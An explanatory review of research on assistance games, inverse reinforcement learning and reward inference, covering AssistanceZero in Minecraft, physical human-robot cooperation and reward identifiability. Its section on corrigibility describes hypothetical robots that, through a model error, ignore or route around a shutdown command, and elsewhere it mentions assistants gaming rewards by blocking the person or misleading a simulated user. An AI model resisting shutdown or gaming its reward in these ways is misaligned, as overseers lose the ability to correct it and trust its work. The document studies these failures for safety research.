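Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in every game with a shared reward, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, and the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. Replacing the literal robot with a pragmatic one therefore can't help a literal human, who already does no better with the literal robot than a pedagogic human does. So if a designer doesn't know how people will behave, wrongly assuming that they are literal is the less harmful mistake.

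Whether the literal or the pragmatic robot is better also depends on how many people signal. In the block game, the pragmatic robot does better when more than a third of people signal.

Milli and Dragan then looked at real behaviour in an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing coloured tiles that were either safe or took away 2 points. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then play a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own. These participants often visited several safe colours and looped over them to show the learner that they were safe.

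The pragmatic robot inferred the rewards less accurately than the literal one from people who were simply playing. It was also slightly less accurate with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because people vary. The teaching model fit only 70% of those asked to teach better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the teaching model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, and it was still more accurate than the literal robot. The people in the experiment must therefore have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

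A better model of teaching may not fix this. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct a small example in which one model gives the same data four times the probability that another does, yet is worse at identifying the hidden goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that people's control over the result matters as well as accuracy. A pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to their actions, whatever they actually do. In the block game, someone who gets the wrong shape from R3 can learn to build upwards next time, whereas practice would not help with R1. This is a reasonable argument for a robot that works with the same person repeatedly, but it depends on people discovering the code, which Lazarski and Fernández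 Fisac did not test. Milli and Dragan suggest instead keeping the robot simple so that people can more easily learn to teach it.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

If neither player starts with a code, they might develop one through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms guaranteed to do this. Earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, worked well in experiments but had no such guarantee.

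In this version, the game repeats for T rounds, and the human's preference can change between rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Assistance regret measures their performance. It is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, multiplied by a factor α, minus the total reward the two players actually earned.

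The guarantee uses α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Because this is slower than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

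In these algorithms, the human plans a good pair of policies, one for each player, then follows their own and rarely changes the plan. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action. Each learner finds by trial which response gets the most reward, and adapts when the human changes the plan.

The 63% comes from a hardness result. Suppose the human can send only three signals, and the assistant knows 20 dishes, each of which satisfies some of the human's possible cravings. The assistant can attach one dish to each signal, so it should pick the three dishes that together satisfy the most cravings. Finding those three is an example of the maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly adding the dish that satisfies the most cravings not yet covered always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and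 colleagues use this to prove that no efficient algorithm for assistance games can guarantee more than 63% with regret that shrinks in the same way, unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The limit applies to the hardest games, and algorithms may do much better in many ordinary ones.

The guarantee holds only under strong conditions. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, which the original assistance game does not require, and the human has to follow the prescribed algorithm. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences can react to what the players have done, regret in some games must grow in proportion to T. With three preferences and two signals, the loss is at least a sixth of a point per round, no matter how many rounds they play. The guarantee may therefore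 not cover a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant's behaviour.

### Does uncertainty secure correction?

The off-switch theorem suggested that a robot with the right kind of uncertainty would accept correction without any special rule. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this reliance on uncertainty is "a feature" or "a bug". The main critic, Carey (2018), argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's incentive to accept correction disappears if the designer gets the prior or the reward model wrong.

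In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 points or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. By that calculation the risky option is worth either 2 points or 54, always more than the safe option, so the robot takes it whatever the human recommends.

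The example then adds a shutdown command, worth 0, before the risky option yields its reward. The faulty robot can learn from the command that θ is 1, but it then expects 54 points from continuing. No value of θ would make it stop. The harmful case occurs 5% of the time and loses 2.5 points on average, more than the human can gain from all the other cases combined. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the part of the model that is wrong. According to Carey, a mistaken prior causes the same failure in a slightly changed version of the example.

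The off-switch theorem is true under its assumption that the robot's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and they left the problem of errors in the robot's model to later work. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when such assumptions have failed.

Building in obedience helps only partly. If the robot in Carey's example must obey the shutdown command, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky option by a route that avoids the command, it takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose works if it loses 0.01 points by avoiding the command, but fails if it gains 0.01 points by doing so. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest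 of the program is wrong, and a robot that has no incentive to remove it.

The essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that a robot in an assistance game (formerly called CIRL) can fail to be corrigible, or willing to accept correction, even without a programming error. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to a bad proposal by telling the robot to switch off. The robot learns that the proposal was bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing something else. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this because the human can then keep "switch off" for cases where no proposal is worth making. Human mistakes and the burden of asking are harder to deal with. People judge short, simple actions more reliably than long plans, but a household robot that asked permission before rinsing each plate would interrupt them too often to be useful.

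One of the essay's advisers replies to Carey in a comment that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. The adviser prefers a robot that asks only when it is truly unsure to one that always defers, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. But the adviser concedes a further problem, called fully updated deference. A robot that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to listen. That may be acceptable if it has learned correctly, but if it has wrongly become certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may explain away their request for chocolate as a bias. Another commenter suggests giving the robot many different models of the person, so that it is less likely to rule out the truth. This makes the failure Carey describes less likely but can't exclude it, since a designer can't list every possible mistake.

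An agent can also be designed to defer to humans without relying on uncertainty about the reward. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the agent five objectives and ranks deference to humans, access to the off switch, honesty and low impact above the reward for the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can outweigh a higher objective. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the off-switch game and extends the guarantees to games with many steps and incomplete information. A sign error in the task reward would then matter much less, but the designer still has to define deference correctly.

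## Do such agents help real people?

Early work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, and a program usually played the human. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested the resulting assistant with 16 people. The assistant helped them, though less than a skilled human assistant did.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

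The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person sees the plan of the house, which appears as a transparent overlay. At each step, both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. With ten block types (including air), there are over 20,000 possible actions, although few are available at any one moment. Both players receive the same reward, which is 1 point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and −1 point for each change that takes it further away.

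An assistant can give some kinds of help with little knowledge of the plan. It can dig out a foundation once the person has marked the outline, but it can't place the final decorations without details that only the person knows. The plans came from houses that people had built for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant only on houses not used in training.

For training, they replaced the person with a fixed model of how people build. The assistant only has to find the best response to that model, which is easier than finding an optimal pair of policies. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the PPO assistant built 0% of the house on average. The simulated person took 203 actions with the assistant and 200 without it.

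Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the PPO assistant's tendency to do almost nothing to the noisy reward. An assistant that can't yet infer the plan puts most blocks in the wrong place, so the clearest early signal is that building loses points. The shared reward also depends on what the person does, which makes the effect of the assistant's own actions hard to detect. The assistant therefore learns to avoid building before it learns to infer the plan.

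Two changes raised the share of the house built by the PPO assistant to 7%. One rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and the other added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant could then earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

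### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero separates the two things that PPO had to learn at once: what the plan is, and what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant can't do this directly, because the reward depends on a plan it cannot see and the next state depends on what the person does. The AssistanceZero network fills these gaps with two extra outputs, making four in total:

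1. The **policy** gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
2. The **value** estimates the total reward still to come.
3. The **goal prediction** gives the probability of each block type at each position in the plan.
4. The **human prediction** gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The search picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the person, and uses the goal prediction to estimate the reward. It continues from the resulting state until it reaches one it has not examined, where it uses the value output. During training it does this 100 times for every step. Training adjusts the goal prediction to match the true plan, which is available to the training program, and the human prediction to match what the simulated person did.

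The goal prediction also makes the enormous number of possible houses manageable. The network outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, instead of listing every house.

Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of stone is only 40%, placing it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the assistant does better by waiting until the person's actions reveal more.

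With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. The person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house that the pair completed rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the gain came from how the network was trained rather than from extra computation during the game. The network also needed memory of earlier steps. In a separate test, a version without it undid slightly more of the house than it built.

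### Which simulated person trains the best assistant?

The assistant trained only with the simulated person, for roughly 8 million steps, so its usefulness depended on how closely the simulation resembled a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. Two learned only from the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning on recordings of people. The other three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the cloned model's probabilities, so it mostly considers actions a person might take.

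The human data consisted of only 18 building sessions, recorded by five people. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant. The three cloned models were trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions, or both, and each piKL model started from one of the cloned models. The table shows both reward-based models, along with the cloned and piKL models that used all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on recordings of people building alone, and lower is better.

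| Simulated person | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL (cloning with search) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, a score of 1.98 means the model typically assigned about a 14% probability to the action the person took. The AlphaZero model typically assigned it about 0.1%.

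The reward-based builders worked far too fast and predicted people badly. The cloned builders predicted people best but worked too slowly, probably because of covariate shift, the build-up of small errors. The piKL builders predicted people almost as well as the cloned ones and built at close to human speed. In tests that paired each assistant with all eight simulated people, the assistants trained with piKL builders did best and those trained with the two reward-based builders did worst.

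This is awkward for IRL because most IRL methods use the Boltzmann-rational model to interpret behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the PPO builder with an entropy bonus to approximate that model, and it predicted real people worst of all eight. A different amount of noise might have improved its predictions, but would not have captured people's systematic biases.

### Sixteen people build with the assistant

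Laidlaw and colleagues then trained AssistanceZero with the best piKL model and compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the person's next action, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other started from that network and learned to copy the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. When the piKL model stood in for the person, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179, while the imitation-trained assistants reduced it only to 240 and 241.

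In the human study, each of the 16 participants built the same house five times. The first attempt was practice. The other four each tested a different condition: no assistant, the assistant that copied the experienced player, AssistanceZero, and an expert human. The order of these four varied between participants, and the researchers did not tell them which assistant they had. The table shows average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with 90% confidence intervals.

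| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

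The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recordings of an expert and might have done better with more. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chat assistants from people's ratings, because it does not fit this game easily. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero uses a small amount of human data better than imitation does, but not whether it beats RLHF.

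The participants also had a fixed plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Someone designing a house while building it would be harder to help.

### Carrying a clothes hanger together

A person can remove a misplaced block in Minecraft with one action, but has to resist a robot arm by hand when it pulls the wrong way. *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) describes a study in which 24 people aged 19 to 77 held one side of a clothes hanger while a Franka robot arm held the other. They moved it nine times between a low peg and two points on a higher rail, and the robot was never told the destination.

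The robot had to infer the person's intention, which was where they wanted to hang the hanger next, and their preference, which was how they liked to get there. Each participant chose an order for moving the hanger across, lowering it and turning it, and kept to that order throughout. The participants chose nine different preferences in total.

During each move, the robot kept a probability for every destination and updated it by Bayes' theorem as the person pulled. After each move it learned the true destination from where the hanger ended up, and then updated its models in three stages:

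1. It adjusted its estimate of the person's reward with one step of maximum-entropy IRL.
2. It computed how someone with that reward would respond to the robot's current policy.
3. It computed its own best policy for working with that person.

Before the first stage, the robot deleted any loop in the recorded path. If the robot had pulled the wrong way and the person had pulled it back, the detour was the robot's mistake and was not evidence of what the person preferred.

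The robot also had its own reward, which determined when it should take the lead. It lost 1 point for an action that the person resisted or that had no effect, and 0.33 points for doing nothing when it could have helped. If the robot is right with probability p, it loses 1 − p points on average for that step by acting, so acting is better only when p is above 0.67. At a fork with two equally likely destinations, the robot waits for the person to choose. In simulations of a second task, carrying a wheel, a larger penalty for waiting made the robot guess at the fork instead.

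Each participant worked with this robot, called the Learner, and with an Imitator that repeated whatever the person had last done from the same starting point. The Imitator chose more correct actions in only one of the nine moves, which was an exact repeat of an earlier one. Participants answered questionnaires after each set of moves, and van der Spaa and colleagues tested whether the Learner scored better:

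| Participants' judgement of the Learner | p-value |
|---|---|
| Made the task easier | 0.006 |
| Supported where they wanted to go | 0.007 |
| Earned more trust | 0.031 |
| Understood their preferences | 0.035 |
| Made them more comfortable | 0.068 |
| Required less physical effort | 0.143 |
| Learned faster | 0.156 |

There were twelve such comparisons, including five on workload. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the comparisons met that threshold. The results for ease and intention come close, and they are consistent with the count of correct actions.

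The physical measure gave a different result. Van der Spaa and colleagues added up the force between person and robot over each move. They expected it to fall with the Learner, but it generally rose when the robot was more active, even if the robot was doing the right thing. A robot that infers the correct destination and route can therefore still be tiring to work with. Many participants also found its straight-line movements unnatural, and several seemed to want it to go faster.

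The Learner needed only nine moves, lasting 2.5 to 4 minutes in total, because the designers had simplified the task to 24 possible hanger states and 26 hand-chosen reward features. In the eighth move, participants changed their minds halfway and took the hanger back. The robot followed them without trouble, but its learning step treated the final destination as the intention for the whole move, which temporarily made its model of the person worse.

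The experiment also didn't measure the simplest alternative, a robot that carries the weight and lets the person lead, although participants tried this mode while getting used to the arm. Since the Imitator was bound to pull the wrong way at some forks, part of the Learner's advantage may come from keeping still at the right times.

### Partners who prefer certain jobs

People may also care about which part of a job they do. Someone unloading a dishwasher might let a robot take the cutlery but want to handle the glasses themselves. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, modelled this with a team reward that has three parts:

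team reward = task reward + human's individual reward + robot's individual reward

The robot knows the first and third parts and has to infer the second. Unlike an ordinary assistance game, where only the human's preferences count, this setup also takes into account the robot's limits, such as a gripper that handles plates better than cups.

The Bayesian Learner starts with a list of possible human rewards and updates the probability of each one after every action. It assumes that people choose actions optimistically, as if the robot will respond in the best possible way. A second version also values actions that leave the person with an informative choice.

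Suppose three bowls and a cup remain in the dishwasher. The cup is worth 7 points to the robot, and a bowl is worth 4 to either the robot or the person. If the robot takes the cup first, the person can only take bowls and the robot learns nothing. If it takes a bowl, the person can choose the cup or a bowl, and may reveal that the cup is worth 10 to them. The team then scores 3 points more by letting the person take the cup than if the robot had taken it.

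Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot with five people. Each participant played an on-screen game, controlling one robot arm while a program controlled another, and the two cleared away objects together. Heavy objects required both arms. Each participant played three rounds with each of four programs. The table gives the average reward in the last round as a share of the best possible.

| Program | Final-round reward |
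|---|---|
| Bayesian Learner that seeks information | 86% |
| Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 62% |
| Pragmatic robot | 48% |

Participants also rated the two Bayesian programs as smoother to work with. Five people are too few to rank the programs, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. In their simulations, seeking information brought no significant improvement, so the gap between 86% and 72% may be due to chance.

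The pragmatic robot came last, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that people often don't signal in the way such robots expect. In the simulations, this robot did best with a human who deliberately taught it, but with real people it did worse than a program that made no assumption about teaching.

### Assistants that hold a conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train language models through an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real chats, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of hidden test cases.

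They expect two benefits over RLHF. First, assistants would learn to ask questions that help only three messages later, which RLHF does little to encourage because it usually rewards single replies. Second, assistants would be rewarded less for replies that merely look good to the person rating them, because a judge with access to the real goal would be harder to fool. Hidden tests would also reward an assistant for fixing bugs the user had not noticed.

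*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) noted that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and extended the theory to goals that people express in words and revise as they talk. Its method, GOOD, has a language model propose goals based on the conversation, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest to guide what the assistant does next.

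*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is the closest match to the proposal, although it is presented as a test of simulated users, not as an assistance game. Suh, Raj and colleagues extracted the user's underlying aim from real conversations and gave it to a simulated user and two judges, but not to the assistant. They then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning over conversations of up to five exchanges.

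They varied only the simulated user. One version was a language model instructed to play a person. Another had learned to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a study, 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
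|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with imitated users vs untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with imitated users vs trained with role-play | 57.3% |

"Untrained" here means the original language model before this extra training. Training the assistant with a role-playing model brought no measurable benefit to real people, although its score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Co-GAIL's test of the MA-GAIL robot showed the same gap between a familiar simulated partner and human behaviour. Using a larger model for the role-play did not significantly help either, but a larger model trained on real conversations produced a better assistant.

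These results support the lesson from Minecraft that a simulated partner should learn from recordings of people. Suh and colleagues used plain imitation and left IRL and adversarial imitation to later work. Their assistant was small, at 3 billion parameters, and the human study covered only writing. The study measured which replies people preferred, not whether such training makes an assistant less deceptive.

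Two papers from October 2026 change other parts of the training method. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a request during training and limits the assistant's interaction with the user, so the assistant must learn which questions are worth asking. It then tests the assistants with people, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. This produced better assistants on a benchmark of real user requests and needed much less computation. However, an assistant could score well by misleading the simulated user, which the separate judge was meant to prevent.

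*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The assistant writes only the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Its training data comes from code written by humans. A language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of that code, and the method keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the first three pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 90%, their combined probability is 77%. A fourth piece at 30% would lower it to 23%, so with a threshold of 50% the assistant learns to stop after the third.

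In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person's ability to influence what happens next stands in for their unknown reward. The method suits work with a lot of routine typing, but it doesn't help with the decisions themselves, which would require the assistant to know what the person wants.

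## When does the inferred reward mislead?

An inferred reward can match every recorded choice and still lead a robot to do something the person would object to. This can happen when several rewards explain the same choices, when the person doesn't choose the way the algorithm assumes, or when they care about something the robot has no feature for.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The ten recordings of people handing over a cup fixed only the difference between the two weights, w₂ − w₁ = 1.39, where w₁ is the cost of a second and w₂ the cost of passing near the face. The weights (0, 1.39) describe a person who doesn't mind waiting, and (1, 2.39) describe one who does. Suppose the robot moves to a room where furniture lengthens the detour to 5 seconds, 4 more than the short path. The detour's advantage is then w₂ − 4w₁, so it is better than the short path by 1.39 under the first pair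 of weights and worse by 1.61 under the second.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Detours if a detour takes 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.39) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| (1, 2.39) | 80% | 60% | 17% |

With the weights (1, 2.39), the robot would pass near the person's face five times in six.

In the original room, (1, 2.39) gives each path exactly 2 points less than (0, 1.39) does, and subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change anyone's choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in longer tasks. If a person follows the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

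R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

where π is the person's policy and v can assign any number to each state. The terms with v are reward shaping, which AIRL tries to remove with its second network.

For the onion sorter, with 96 states and six actions, the algorithm has to find 576 rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only five independent numbers per state, or 480 in total. That leaves 96 numbers undetermined, one for each state, however many recordings there are.

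As long as the environment stays the same, this ambiguity does little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on a proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes: shaping, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. As an example of the last change, if a gripper drops one onion in ten, a reward of 1 for every attempt to lift has the same average as a reward of 1.11 for a successful lift and 0 for a drop. Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, but a change in the environment can make either of them matter. If a new gripper drops half the onions, the two lifting rewards average 1 and 0.56.

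A demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does. Their actions show which option is best but not by how much, so the same actions can fit two rewards that have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The occasional short paths in the cup recordings are useful because their frequency shows how strongly people prefer the detour.

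A user can't detect the ambiguity from a good fit, because all these rewards fit the recordings equally well. The user could compute several rewards that fit, for example from different starting guesses, and compare the robot's plans for the new room before it moves. If the plans disagree, the recordings don't determine which one is right. This check takes computing time but no human effort.

### Which extra demonstrations help

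In the cup example, recordings with a 3-second detour were enough to determine both weights. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the reward is determined up to a constant when someone with the same reward acts in two environments that differ enough in how actions affect what happens next, or acts with two different discount factors. An action-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, so changing what follows allows an algorithm to separate the two. In practice, a researcher can rearrange a room more easily than change how impatient a person is.

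For the onion sorter, two environments would give 576 equations for 192 unknown state values. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Cao and colleagues also assume the algorithm knows both policies exactly, but a finite set of recordings can only provide estimates.

A deadline can also help identify the reward, because the future matters less as the end approaches. Suppose actions have predictable results, the person can stay in the starting state, and every state can be reached within d steps. If the algorithm is also given the reward for the final state, a task lasting at least d + 1 steps determines the rest of the reward up to a constant. The person has to repeat the task many times, since one long recording doesn't show how their behaviour changes near the deadline.

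Because each new environment takes up a demonstrator's time, the algorithm from Villin and colleagues chooses where to request each demonstration by measuring how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in the weights. Adding 1 to both cup weights changes behaviour a great deal when the detour takes 5 seconds but not at all when it takes 2, so no number of demonstrations with the 2-second detour could detect the change. For small, fully known environments and rewards that are weighted sums of features, an engineer can compute which weight changes would go undetected before collecting any demonstrations.

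The method first collects demonstrations in all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that should reveal most about the least certain weights. Villin and colleagues tested it with simulated experts in sets of 100 random mazes. Without the opening round, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance achieved with 100 demonstrations collected by going through the mazes in turn.

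They also trained on sets of ten environments and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. When the training environments differed from each other to varying degrees, the worst loss in the new environments was 12.6 with active choice, 19.6 when the environments were used in turn and 24.4 when all demonstrations came from one environment. Behaviour cloning had a worst loss of 20.0, so learning a reward brought little benefit over copying the demonstrations unless the algorithm also chose its environments well. When every training environment provided the same information, active choice had no advantage, because no method of choosing can supply information that all the available environments lack.

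The algorithm often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The simulated expert then wandered evenly, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. A person in an impossible maze would probably stop or ask for help, so this part of the saving may not carry over to human demonstrators.

### If no one can demonstrate again

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a robot that has to act in a new environment with only the original recordings. The robot could plan for any one reward that fits the recordings, for the worst reward that fits, or, as in Bayesian IRL, for the average of all the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli consider the first too optimistic, and the second often too cautious and hard to compute, so they derive a formula for the average.

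An average over reward functions depends on the weight each one gets. Bayesian methods often give equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this equal weighting makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has given a demonstration, and they construct weightings that avoid this.

Averaging takes no extra human effort, but it doesn't reveal what the person wants. The average of (0, 1.39) and (1, 2.39) is (0.5, 1.89). With a 5-second detour, these weights favour the short path by 0.11 points. A robot that always took the higher-scoring path would pass near everyone's face, including people who would gladly wait.

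### People who don't choose as the model assumes

The results so far require a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong. They measure this distance from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward that far from the true one may have almost nothing to do with it.

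| Error in the model or data | Can the distance from the true reward be guaranteed to stay small? |
|---|---|
| Wrong rationality parameter β | Yes, the ranking of policies is still correct |
| Wrong discount factor, by any amount | No, not even below 0.5 |
| Wrong transition probabilities, by any amount | No, not even below 0.5 |
| Small errors in the observed policy | No, not even below 1 |

The result for β comes from Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). As in the cup example, a wrong β only multiplies the whole reward by a constant.

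Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward misleading. Suppose the cup robot can go straight to the person or stop first at a side table. Take any reward that fits the recordings, then add 950 points for reaching the table and subtract 1,000 for the next step. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the changes cancel, because 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, and the new reward fits just as well. If the person's real discount factor is 0.94, the changes leave 950 − 940 = 10 points in favour of stopping at the table. Larger changes would leave a larger error, however small the difference between the two discount factors.

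A wrong belief about the environment can have a similar effect. Suppose a step to the right on a slippery floor ends up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each result has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal, so someone walking there would behave the same under both rewards. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

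When preferences are weak, small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. A person who takes the detour 51% of the time has almost the same policy as one who takes it 49% of the time, but they prefer opposite paths. Excluding rewards with small values doesn't remove this problem, because most of a large reward may be shaping that doesn't affect behaviour.

These are worst-case results. In the side-table example, it took changes of about 1,000 points to create an error of 10, and an algorithm that favours simple rewards might never produce them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the failures. The two cup weights, for instance, cannot express a bonus for reaching a side table. But the restriction helps only if the true reward is among those allowed.

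Villin and colleagues obtain a milder result under stronger assumptions, namely that the features are known and their weights are limited in size. If the expert departs from their model, for instance because the assumed β is wrong, the error in their guarantee grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. They measure the resulting policies' performance rather than the distance between rewards.

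People depart from the standard models in known ways. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount hyperbolically. For example, someone may prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow, yet prefer £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. No fixed discount factor predicts both choices. People are also often sensitive to risk, but most IRL methods assume they care only about the average result. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them.

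An algorithm may also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a chair blocked the short path in eight of the ten cup recordings, and the person took the short path both times it was open. The eight detours then give no evidence about the person's preferences, and the two free choices suggest a preference for the short path. An algorithm that didn't account for the chair would infer a preference for the long one. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that this type of error can be catastrophic.

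It is hard to learn both the model of human behaviour and the reward from the same recordings, because a person who keeps taking the detour may like it and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that looks for the simplest joint explanation can always arrive at unsatisfactory answers of this kind. Shah and colleagues tried learning the model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

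Again, a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is correct. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the inferred reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly but can still be badly wrong. It would be more useful to repeat the inference with a slightly different discount factor or slightly different transition probabilities. If the robot's plans change substantially, they depend on an assumption that nobody can specify so precisely. This test needs only computing time, whereas building a more accurate model of people takes much more human effort, because researchers have to observe choices in situations where they already know what the person wants.

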